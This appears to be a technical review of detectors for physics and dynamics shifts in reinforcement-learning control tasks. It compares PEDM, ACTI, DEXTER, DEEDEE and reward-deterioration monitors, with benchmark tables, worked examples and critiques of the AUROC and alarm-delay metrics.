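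With a smaller factor, c = 1.15, stronger gravity and scaled increments both add 0.03 m/s to the falling speed in one step. Stronger gravity changes the height by an extra 0.0006 metres, and scaled increments change it by an extra 0.0036 metres. If the model's errors are Gaussian and independent, with typical sizes of 0.03 m/s in velocity and 0.001 metres in height, stronger gravity gives 0.68 nats of evidence per step and scaled increments give 7.0, about ten times as much. An ideal detector would then detect scaled increments within a step or two but might need a dozen or more steps to detect stronger gravity.

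This advantage depends on the detector. PEDM adds up squared errors without dividing each by its typical size, so a height error of 0.0036 barely counts beside a velocity error of 0.03, and the stand-in raises the sum by only 1.4% more than the gravity change does. The advantage also shrinks if the model predicts height poorly, falling from tenfold to about 13% when the typical height error is 0.01 metres. Testing PEDM with the stand-in would still overstate its ability to detect a heavier body in flight, because the real change produces no residual there.

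An experimenter can test a stand-in before using it. From each of a set of recorded states, they take one step with the physics parameter changed and, starting again from the same state, one step with the stand-in. If the two next states differ by much less than the detector's usual prediction error, the stand-in is good enough for that detector.

### The dynamics tests in OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench so that other researchers could add their own detectors and faults, and they demonstrated it on LunarLander. They trained one policy, which got a return of about 230, and froze it. They fitted eight detectors to data from 30 nominal runs of up to 500 steps. They tested each of nine faults on 20 episodes, with the fault starting at step 166. Five faults corrupt the recorded observations, and the other four act while the policy is flying the lander.

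The table covers the four live faults and names the detector with the highest AUROC on each. The false alarm column gives the share of clean steps flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the shifted steps. The delays use each detector's own threshold, and a detector that never raises an alarm gets a delay of 334 steps.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Its delay (steps) | Shortest delay of any detector (steps) |
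|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 | 27 |
| Scaling that ramps up over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 | 81 |
| Scaling only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 | 146 |
| Stuck actuator | Density estimate | 0.919 | 51% | 45 | 32 |

By comparison, the best detector scored at least 0.998 on three of the five observation faults. The score of 0.927 matches the paper's result for a factor of 2.2 in a separate test of different severities, so each step moved the lander more than twice as far as it should have. This is a much larger disturbance than a modest change in payload.

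PEDM ranked the shifted steps well but raised its alarm very late, and on the main-engine fault it raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out nominal data, which Mittag and colleagues describe as conservative, and most of the shifted scores stayed below it. On constant scaling, a detector that summarises a short window of recent states had an AUROC of 0.899 and raised its alarm after 27 steps. It would have been the better choice for an operator there, if its false alarm rate was acceptable.

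The low score on the main-engine fault comes partly from the labels. The benchmark labels every step after the onset as shifted, but the physics is normal whenever the main engine is off. If a detector separated the affected steps perfectly and could only guess on the rest, an AUROC of 0.636 would correspond to the engine firing on 27% of the steps. PEDM may therefore have detected many of the altered transitions and still scored poorly. Scoring the engine-on steps separately would show whether it did. Mittag and colleagues regard this fault as the strictest test of whether a detector uses the action.

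The stuck actuator is the most realistic of the four changes, since a jammed control repeats an old command. The density detector measures how rare the current state is in the nominal data. Mittag and colleagues warn that its win here should not be taken as a sign that it identifies actuator faults. The lander drifted into unusual states, and the detector responded to those.

All of these results come from one policy on one body, and Mittag and colleagues call their live faults proxies specific to LunarLander. None of the results cover detection of a heavier lander or stronger gravity, though the gravity case would be easy to add.

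### Clean scores from the same time steps

Mittag and colleagues computed their reported AUROCs with their matched-time comparison against clean runs, not with the older method of comparing steps before and after the onset in one episode.

Suppose a detector's scores on a clean run are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, because its predictions get worse as the lander nears the ground. If the experimenter marks an onset after the third step but changes nothing, the older method gives an AUROC of 1.0, since 4, 5 and 6 all exceed 1, 2 and 3. The matched method compares 4, 5 and 6 with themselves and gives 0.5. If a real fault adds 0.5 to each score after the onset, the older method still gives 1.0, while the matched method gives 0.67 because the effect is small.

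Mittag and colleagues measured this drift on LunarLander by scoring clean runs with a false onset. The detector they call Lyapunov divergence, which looks for trajectories spreading apart, scored 0.812 although the runs contained no fault. PEDM and four others scored between 0.64 and 0.68. The density detector scored 0.376 because its scores fall during a normal flight, so the older method would have put it at a disadvantage. Averaged over all nine faults, PEDM's AUROC was 0.935 with the older method and 0.874 with the matched one.

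Mittag and colleagues also report a simpler correction, which they use only as a diagnostic. It subtracts the clean-run AUROC from the raw one and adds 0.5. For PEDM this gives between 0.76 and 0.80, well below the matched figure of 0.874. The subtraction penalises detectors whose scores drift too heavily, because a raw AUROC can't go above 1.0 and so leaves them little room to show a real effect.

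Matching by time has its own weakness, because the two runs separate after the fault starts. At step 300 the clean lander may be hovering over the pad while the faulty one is tumbling, so a detector can score well by noticing the tumble. Mittag and colleagues include these consequences on purpose. They matter to an operator, but the score then combines the effects of the altered physics and of the unusual states that follow. An operator also has no matching clean run for a real flight, so the matched score is little help in choosing a threshold.

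### The transition irreversibility study

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* extends the same team's benchmark to fifteen detectors and six tasks: LunarLander, Acrobot, HalfCheetah, Ant, Humanoid and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. The team trained ten policies for each task and treated each policy as one independent observation, which removes the main weakness of the LunarLander demonstration. The fault begins a third of the way through each run.

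Their new detector, ACTI, uses two neural networks. One predicts the change in state from the current state and action, and the other works backwards from the next state. The raw score is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to the observed step:

i(t) = log q_f(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) − log q_r(s(t) | s(t+1), a(t))

The idea was that a step that is hard to predict in both directions would cancel out. The detector measures how far i(t) is from its clean-run average at the same time step, divides that by its usual spread there, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Comparing with clean runs at each time step builds into the detector a form of matching that an operator could use.

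The backward model added no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward model had the same AUROC within the uncertainty and raised its alarm about two steps sooner, and the researchers recommend it. The averaging accounted for more of the improvement. At the middle severity, a 20-step average raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the delay by about four steps.

The main result, an average AUROC of 0.958 for ACTI against 0.917 for PEDM, includes no scaled increments. Before testing any detector, the team screened the 54 combinations of task and fault and kept only the four faults that worked on every task for the main comparison. These are sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the recorded observations, and a stuck actuator. Only the stuck actuator acts on the moving body.

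Scaled increments failed the screening on HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid because strong versions made the simulation numerically unstable. This is probably because scaling acts like a longer time step, and stiff contacts and joints need short ones. Suppose the simulator normally removes 90% of a small joint error in one step. Multiplying that correction by 2.5 removes 225% of the error, which leaves one that is 25% larger with the opposite sign, and it keeps growing with each step. The stand-in therefore fails on the bodies where a test of changed mass or friction would be most useful.

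The team reports the scaled changes separately for the tasks that passed. The next table gives matched-time AUROC averaged over five severity levels. The forward-backward column shows ACTI without the action. The full version scored within 0.01 of that column on five of the eight rows.

| Task and change | PEDM | Forward-backward, states only | Features of recent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, constant scaling | 0.790 | 0.803 | 0.723 |
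| LunarLander, ramp | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.657 |
| Acrobot, constant scaling | 0.948 | 0.936 | 0.621 |
| Acrobot, ramp | 0.894 | 0.879 | 0.584 |
| Acrobot, one action only | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.490 |
| Breakout, constant scaling | 0.727 | 0.890 | 0.917 |
| Breakout, ramp | 0.667 | 0.809 | 0.847 |
| Breakout, one action only | 0.600 | 0.897 | 0.586 |

PEDM does about as well as the newer method on the two physical tasks but falls behind on Breakout, which has no masses or friction. In Breakout, the detectors receive a random projection of the last four frames, and the experimenters scale changes in the projected values. The Breakout results are therefore evidence about unusual image sequences, not altered physics.

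PEDM's score on LunarLander is much lower here than the 0.927 in the earlier benchmark, mostly because this score averages weak and strong versions of the fault. The earlier paper's five severities also average 0.79. The two papers choose their severities differently, so the averages agree this closely partly by chance.

The two papers also use the name "action-conditioned dynamics" for opposite edits. When the chosen action occurs, the benchmark enlarges the increments, while the later study shrinks them by up to 80%. The later study required the triggering action to occur on 20% to 80% of clean steps, and it excluded LunarLander from this test because at least one policy fell outside that range. The benchmark's hardest fault might not have met this requirement.

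ACTI's average delay was 11.1 steps and PEDM's was 12.5, compared with a mean of 272 for PEDM in the benchmark. The two studies used different faults and different thresholds. The later study set its threshold at the level that 5% of clean scores exceed. Random alarms on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps to produce the first one, so much of the apparent speed comes from accepting a high false alarm rate.

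The researchers describe their live faults as proxies whose fidelity varies considerably between tasks. They set severity levels using a single pilot policy, and the levels rank faults only within a task, so a level 3 fault may not do the same harm on Acrobot as on LunarLander. Every fault begins at a fixed step, and the study includes no real sensor noise, worn hardware or combined faults. The researchers lowered the minimum number of shared faults from six to four after screening but before running any detector.

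## Small and large shifts compared, and what an alarm is worth

A detector that responds to a physics change should score higher when the change is larger. Nasvytis and colleagues tested this with a minor and a severe mass change in cart-pole and Reacher. They took their scenarios from the paper that introduced PEDM, where a minor disturbance moves the original value by 1% and a severe one by up to 100%. They don't restate the mass factors, so their severe change could be anything up to doubling every body part's mass.

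### One mass change at two sizes

The table compares PEDM with DEXTER, the detector that uses windows of ten states. The delays come from the CUSUM rule described earlier, set to a 1% false alarm rate per episode, and a missed shift counts as a delay of about 200 steps.

| Body | Detector | AUROC, minor | AUROC, severe | Delay, minor (steps) | Delay, severe (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | PEDM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 151.3 | 2.9 |
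| Cart-pole | DEXTER | 0.75 | 0.66 | 46.2 | 50.9 |
| Reacher | PEDM | 0.64 | 0.56 | 199.3 | 201.0 |
| Reacher | DEXTER | 0.71 | 0.73 | 53.7 | 52.1 |

PEDM's results on cart-pole are much as the equations predict. Raising every mass by 1% has almost the same effect as weakening the push by 1%, which changes the pole's new angular velocity by only 0.003 rad/s in the cart-pole step worked out earlier. PEDM was barely better than chance at detecting the 1% mass increase, but it detected the severe change within three steps on average.

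On Reacher, PEDM apparently raised no alarm in any episode with the severe mass change. It scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the other four severe disturbances, none of which alters a physics parameter. Its average over all five is 0.89, close to the 0.90 in the original paper, so the original paper's average probably hid the same failure.

Nasvytis and colleagues don't discuss this result, but the equation of motion may explain it. If only mass resisted the motors, doubling every mass would have the same effect as halving every action, and PEDM scored 0.95 on scaled actions. But MuJoCo arm models often also give each joint damping and a fixed extra inertia for the motor's rotor, and neither depends on the links' masses. Suppose the rotor contributes 0.04 kg·m² and the links 0.01. Doubling the links' masses raises the total inertia from 0.05 to 0.06, so the same torque produces 17% less acceleration,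 whereas halving the action halves the torque.

A heavier arm would also sag on every step if gravity pulled on it. The near-chance score therefore suggests that gravity has little effect in this model, or that the severe factor was well below 2.

The alarm rule had a separate problem on Reacher, where PEDM's average delay was above 190 steps in three out of four cases, even on severe disturbances with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while CUSUM adds up their sizes. Suppose nominal scores are usually about 1 and a shift raises them to 3. The AUROC is then nearly perfect, and the sum grows by 2 per step, reaching 200 after 100 steps. But if one held-out nominal episode contains ten steps with a score of 30, its sum reaches 290. With fewer than 100 held-out episodes, the 1% threshold is close to the highest of their sums, so the shift might never trigger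 an alarm.

### Why the window detector did worse on severe changes

Oddly, DEXTER's score on cart-pole fell from 0.75 to 0.66 when the mass change grew. It also beat PEDM on every other minor disturbance except the action offset on cart-pole, and lost to it on every other severe one. Nasvytis and colleagues say they expected this because DEXTER needs a longer stretch of data to extract its features. That can explain why DEXTER is slower than PEDM after a severe change, but not why a change up to 100 times larger would be harder to detect, since only the first nine windows after the onset mix nominal and shifted states.

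Part of the explanation may be how they report AUROC. They treat the test as two-sided and print the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so if a detector's scores fall after the onset, a raw AUROC of 0.25 becomes 0.75. In the original PEDM experiments, unusual opening steps pulled some AUROCs below 0.5. The nearest-neighbour detector got 0.27 on minor cart-pole disturbances and 0.49 on severe ones, which would become 0.73 and 0.51. A severe disturbance that raised the later scores would therefore make the detector look worse.

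If DEXTER's scores follow the same pattern, its lead on minor changes reflects the shape of the episode. The ten scores on minor changes support this, since they all lie between 0.71 and 0.76 even though the disturbances have little in common. PEDM's drop from 0.64 to 0.56 on Reacher could likewise be a rise from 0.36 to 0.56.

The alarm times fit this account less well. CUSUM responds only to high scores, yet DEXTER's average delay of 46.2 steps on the minor cart-pole change means it raised an alarm in at least 77% of the episodes. Its delay was between 42 and 56 steps in 16 of the 20 tests, almost regardless of the disturbance or its size. Either DEXTER detects a 1% change in mass that is hardly detectable with a dynamics model, or its alarms come from something that happens in clean episodes too. The rule's alarm rate on clean test episodes would distinguish these explanations, but Nasvytis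 and colleagues don't report it. A matched comparison with clean runs, like the one in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, would also help.

### The DEEDEE retests

*DEEDEE* replaces DEXTER's 794 features per state value with two. One is the average over the last ten steps. The other measures how similar the latest value x is to the other nine:

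k = s · exp(−d / σ²), where d = Σ (x − xᵢ)²

Here s and σ are tuning constants. When a body holds still, d is near zero and k is near its maximum, s. Movement lowers k. Scoring then works as in DEXTER. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

The 2025 experiments reuse the two sizes of mass change, on Pusher and Reacher:

| Detector | Pusher, minor | Pusher, severe | Reacher, minor | Reacher, severe |
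|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| DEXTER | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DEEDEE | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DEEDEE, average only | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| DEEDEE, similarity only | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Two of DEXTER's Reacher scores were probably copied incorrectly. They are identical to its Pusher scores, whereas the 2024 paper gives 0.71 and 0.73. DEXTER's other eight Reacher scores all match that paper. *DEEDEE* gives a third value in its text, 0.76, for the severe case. With the 2024 figures, DEXTER and DEEDEE score about the same on Reacher.

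DEEDEE's scores hardly depend on the size of the change. On Reacher it scored 0.72 for both sizes, and each feature used alone also scored the same for both. A detector that responded to mass should separate the severe change better. DEEDEE's features mainly describe where the arm is and whether it is moving. Position and movement follow a regular course in every episode, which alone could produce scores well away from 0.5. The retests are therefore weak evidence that DEEDEE detects a heavier arm, though they are good evidence that it needs little compute.

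### Stopping a robot before it drops a box

An early and accurate alarm is only useful if the robot can then do something better than carry on. Haider and colleagues (2024) examined this with a simulated seven-joint arm that picks up a box from a table and moves it to a target. The policy controls the gripper's movement and receives 25 values describing the gripper, the box and the target. It succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes of the unaltered task.

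They then ran the frozen policy for 100 episodes under each of five changes, applied from the first step. They made the box 20 times heavier, doubled its size in each dimension, replaced it with a sphere, started it near the edge of the table, or made it slide at 0.25 m/s. Making the box heavier changes only a physics parameter, while starting it near the edge leaves the dynamics unchanged.

Haider and colleagues measured safety by whether the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. The fallback was to stop moving the arm. To find out which drops it could prevent, they recreated each episode that ended in a drop and switched to the fallback one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until the drop no longer happened.

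| Change | Successes | Drops | Preventable drops | Average warning needed (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | | |
| Heavy box | 82 | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Big box | 14 | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Start near the edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

Task success does not measure safety here, because the robot can drop the box and still complete the task. With the heavy box there were 30 drops but only 18 failures, so this happened in at least 12 episodes. The fallback, stopping the arm, also limits what any detector can achieve. It does little for a box that is already sliding off the table, so even a perfect detector would not have prevented 41 of the 68 drops with the moving box.

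### Three ways to count a correct alarm

Haider and colleagues argue that a designer must decide what "unknown" means before choosing a detector. The strictest definition treats everything that did not occur in training as unknown, which rules out any generalisation. Looser definitions are based on single states, whole trajectories, transitions, hidden parameters such as friction, or expected reward. They tested one detector for each of the first three, using nearest neighbours for single states, an LSTM for trajectories and PEDM for transitions.

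The first test was the usual machine-learning one, which counts every step of an altered episode as unknown. The second set each threshold so that 1% of nominal steps exceeded it, and measured how long before a drop the alarm came. The nearest-neighbour detector and the LSTM often raised their alarms for the sphere only after the drop, despite AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98.

Finally, they counted an alarm as correct only if it came early enough for the fallback to prevent a drop. The table lists the nearest-neighbour detector, the LSTM and PEDM in that order. The false alarm column gives the share of drop-free altered episodes in which the detector raised an alarm.

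| Change | AUROC for the change | Drops flagged in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy box | 0.76; 0.77; 0.78 | 10%; 13%; 43% | 40%; 54%; 56% |
| Big box | 0.99; 0.99; 0.99 | 83%; 94%; 98% | 100%; 98%; 98% |
| Sphere | 0.97; 0.98; 0.98 | 58%; 69%; 81% | 97%; 97%; 98% |
| Start near the edge | 0.83; 0.73; 0.77 | 92%; 67%; 75% | 86%; 70%; 52% |
| Moving box | 0.95; 0.98; 0.98 | 18%; 32%; 29% | 100%; 100%; 100% |

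The three detectors have almost the same AUROC on the heavy box, but PEDM flagged 13 of the 30 drops in time and the nearest-neighbour detector flagged only 3. PEDM also raised alarms in 39 of the 70 episodes without a drop. Tossing a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to stop the robot would have prevented about 15 drops and stopped about 35 safe episodes, which is slightly better on both counts. At most 18 of the episodes without a drop were failures, so stopping the robot at every PEDM alarm would have interrupted at least 21 episodes that would otherwise have succeeded.

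The heavy box is hard to detect partly because the observations contain no forces, so its weight has no visible effect until the gripper touches it. The steps before contact look nominal, but the AUROC test labels them as shifted. By the ceiling formula used earlier, 1 − p/2, a perfect detector would score an AUROC of 0.78 if the weight had no visible effect on 44% of the steps.

The threshold may also explain some of the alarms. These episodes last 50 steps by default, and if each nominal step has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, about 40% of nominal episodes will contain at least one alarm. The nearest-neighbour detector raised alarms in 40% of the safe heavy-box episodes, so it may not have responded to the weight at all.

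The test that starts the box near the edge of the table shows that the ranking of detectors depends on how a shift is defined. The nearest-neighbour detector did best, flagging 11 of the 12 drops in time, because the box starts in an extreme position. Under a definition based on transitions, nothing has changed in this test, and PEDM's alarms probably come from errors in its learned model, which had little data from the edge.

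These figures come from replaying episodes, and no alarm stopped the robot during operation. The replays show the latest step at which stopping helps, but an earlier stop could still go wrong, for example if the gripper has a poor hold on the box. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are sensitive but not very specific, because they find unfamiliar situations without indicating which are dangerous.

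### Monitoring the reward

A monitor can also test directly for a loss of performance. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, record the rewards of a frozen policy over many nominal episodes and test whether later rewards are lower. The test doesn't need states, actions or a model of the body.

Comparing average returns wastes information because some steps have much noisier rewards than others. Rewards are also correlated, on HalfCheetah over hundreds of steps. Greenberg and Mannor therefore treat the T rewards of an episode as a single vector X, estimate its covariance matrix Σ from the nominal episodes, and compute the weighted sum

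S = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1 is a vector of ones. The monitor raises an alarm when S is too low. If the rewards are normally distributed, they prove that no test is better at detecting an equal drop on every step.

Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with variances 1 and 100, and a fault lowers both by 1. Their plain sum falls by 2 and has a standard deviation of about 10, so the drop is 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum, which gives the noisier reward a hundredth of the weight, falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of 1.005, so the drop is about one standard deviation, five times as much. In Greenberg and Mannor's pendulum experiments, the variances of different steps differed by up to five orders of magnitude.

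A second version handles faults that affect only part of an episode by adding up the lowest 90% of the weighted rewards, so that a few improved steps can't hide a loss. The threshold is set by simulating the monitor on whole episodes drawn at random from the nominal recordings, which preserves the correlations within each episode. It allows a false alarm in 5% of blocks of 30 episodes on the pendulum and of 50 on HalfCheetah, and the measured rates were close to 5%.

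For their physics changes, Greenberg and Mannor altered mass and gravity on HalfCheetah, rod length and mass on the pendulum, and leg size on a humanoid. They also raised the penalty for large actions and added noise to the pendulum's actions. In most scenarios, their tests detected the deterioration more often than CUSUM or a comparison of means. They plot but don't tabulate the detection rates for mass and gravity, so the most specific figures are for the action penalty.

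The monitor on HalfCheetah used two windows at the same time, one covering the last 5 episodes and the other the last 50. A 30% increase in the action penalty triggered an alarm through the short window, but a 10% increase triggered one only through the long window, which covers 50,000 steps. A long window also dilutes a new fault, because five episodes after the onset, 45 of its 50 episodes are still nominal.

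A reward monitor does not flag most harmless shifts because they don't show up in the rewards. The severe cart-pole disturbances reduced the policy's return by only about 2%, so a reward monitor would need many episodes to raise an alarm, whereas PEDM flagged the severe mass change in 2.9 steps. Relying on rewards also delays the detection of harmful shifts. In Gymnasium's cart-pole, every step earns a reward of 1 until the episode ends, so the rewards give no warning before the policy fails.

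The weighted test can also raise an alarm when the return has not fallen. When Greenberg and Mannor shortened the pendulum, the average reward rose in some cases, but the rewards on a few heavily weighted steps fell slightly and triggered the test. They regard this as an advantage because it can reveal a change before it does more damage. When they lengthened the pendulum, small gains on the heavily weighted steps hid losses elsewhere. Running the weighted test together with ordinary tests made the monitor reliable across all their scenarios, but slightly less sensitive.

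Reward monitoring also requires a reward at deployment, which Haider and colleagues say is usually missing. A runner's speed is easy to measure, but a reward that depends on an object's exact position may be available only in the simulator. The reward also has to reflect the harm. The pick-and-place reward has no penalty for dropping the box, so it would understate the danger in the 12 or more heavy-box episodes that ended in success.

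### Any change or a change that matters

Detecting any change can give a warning before anything goes wrong. A motor that has lost 10% of its strength may not reduce performance on a flat floor but then fail on a ramp, and an engineer would want to find the fault before the robot reaches the ramp. Detecting any change also helps with safety. A designer can rely on tests of a policy only while the tested conditions hold, and an alarm for any departure shows when they no longer do.

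Nearly every real robot differs slightly from its simulator, and a more accurate detector makes this a bigger problem because it flags smaller differences. A detector with a perfect dynamics model would flag every heavy-box episode as soon as the gripper lifted the box, including the 70 without a drop. Raising the threshold would remove alarms for slight shifts, but it can't separate those 70 episodes from the other 30, since the box had the same weight in all of them. Something else decided whether the box dropped, perhaps how well the gripper held it, and a detector that measures only the size of the dynamics shift can't pick that up.

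Reward monitoring has the opposite weakness. It protects poorly against a single severe accident, but it suits gradual wear, where a few bad episodes do little harm and an operator wants to know when to retrain or repair. Greenberg and Mannor suggest testing against a small permitted loss instead of no loss. This would let an operator state how much deterioration is acceptable, but the operator would still have to wait for the loss to occur.

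How useful these alarms are depends on how much a false alarm disrupts the task. With the heavy box, PEDM's alarms would have prevented 13 drops and stopped the robot needlessly 39 times, which is worthwhile only if a drop is worse than three needless stops. If the arm instead lowered the box to the table, checked its weight and then continued, a false alarm would delay the task by a few seconds rather than end it, and an operator could tolerate many more of them.
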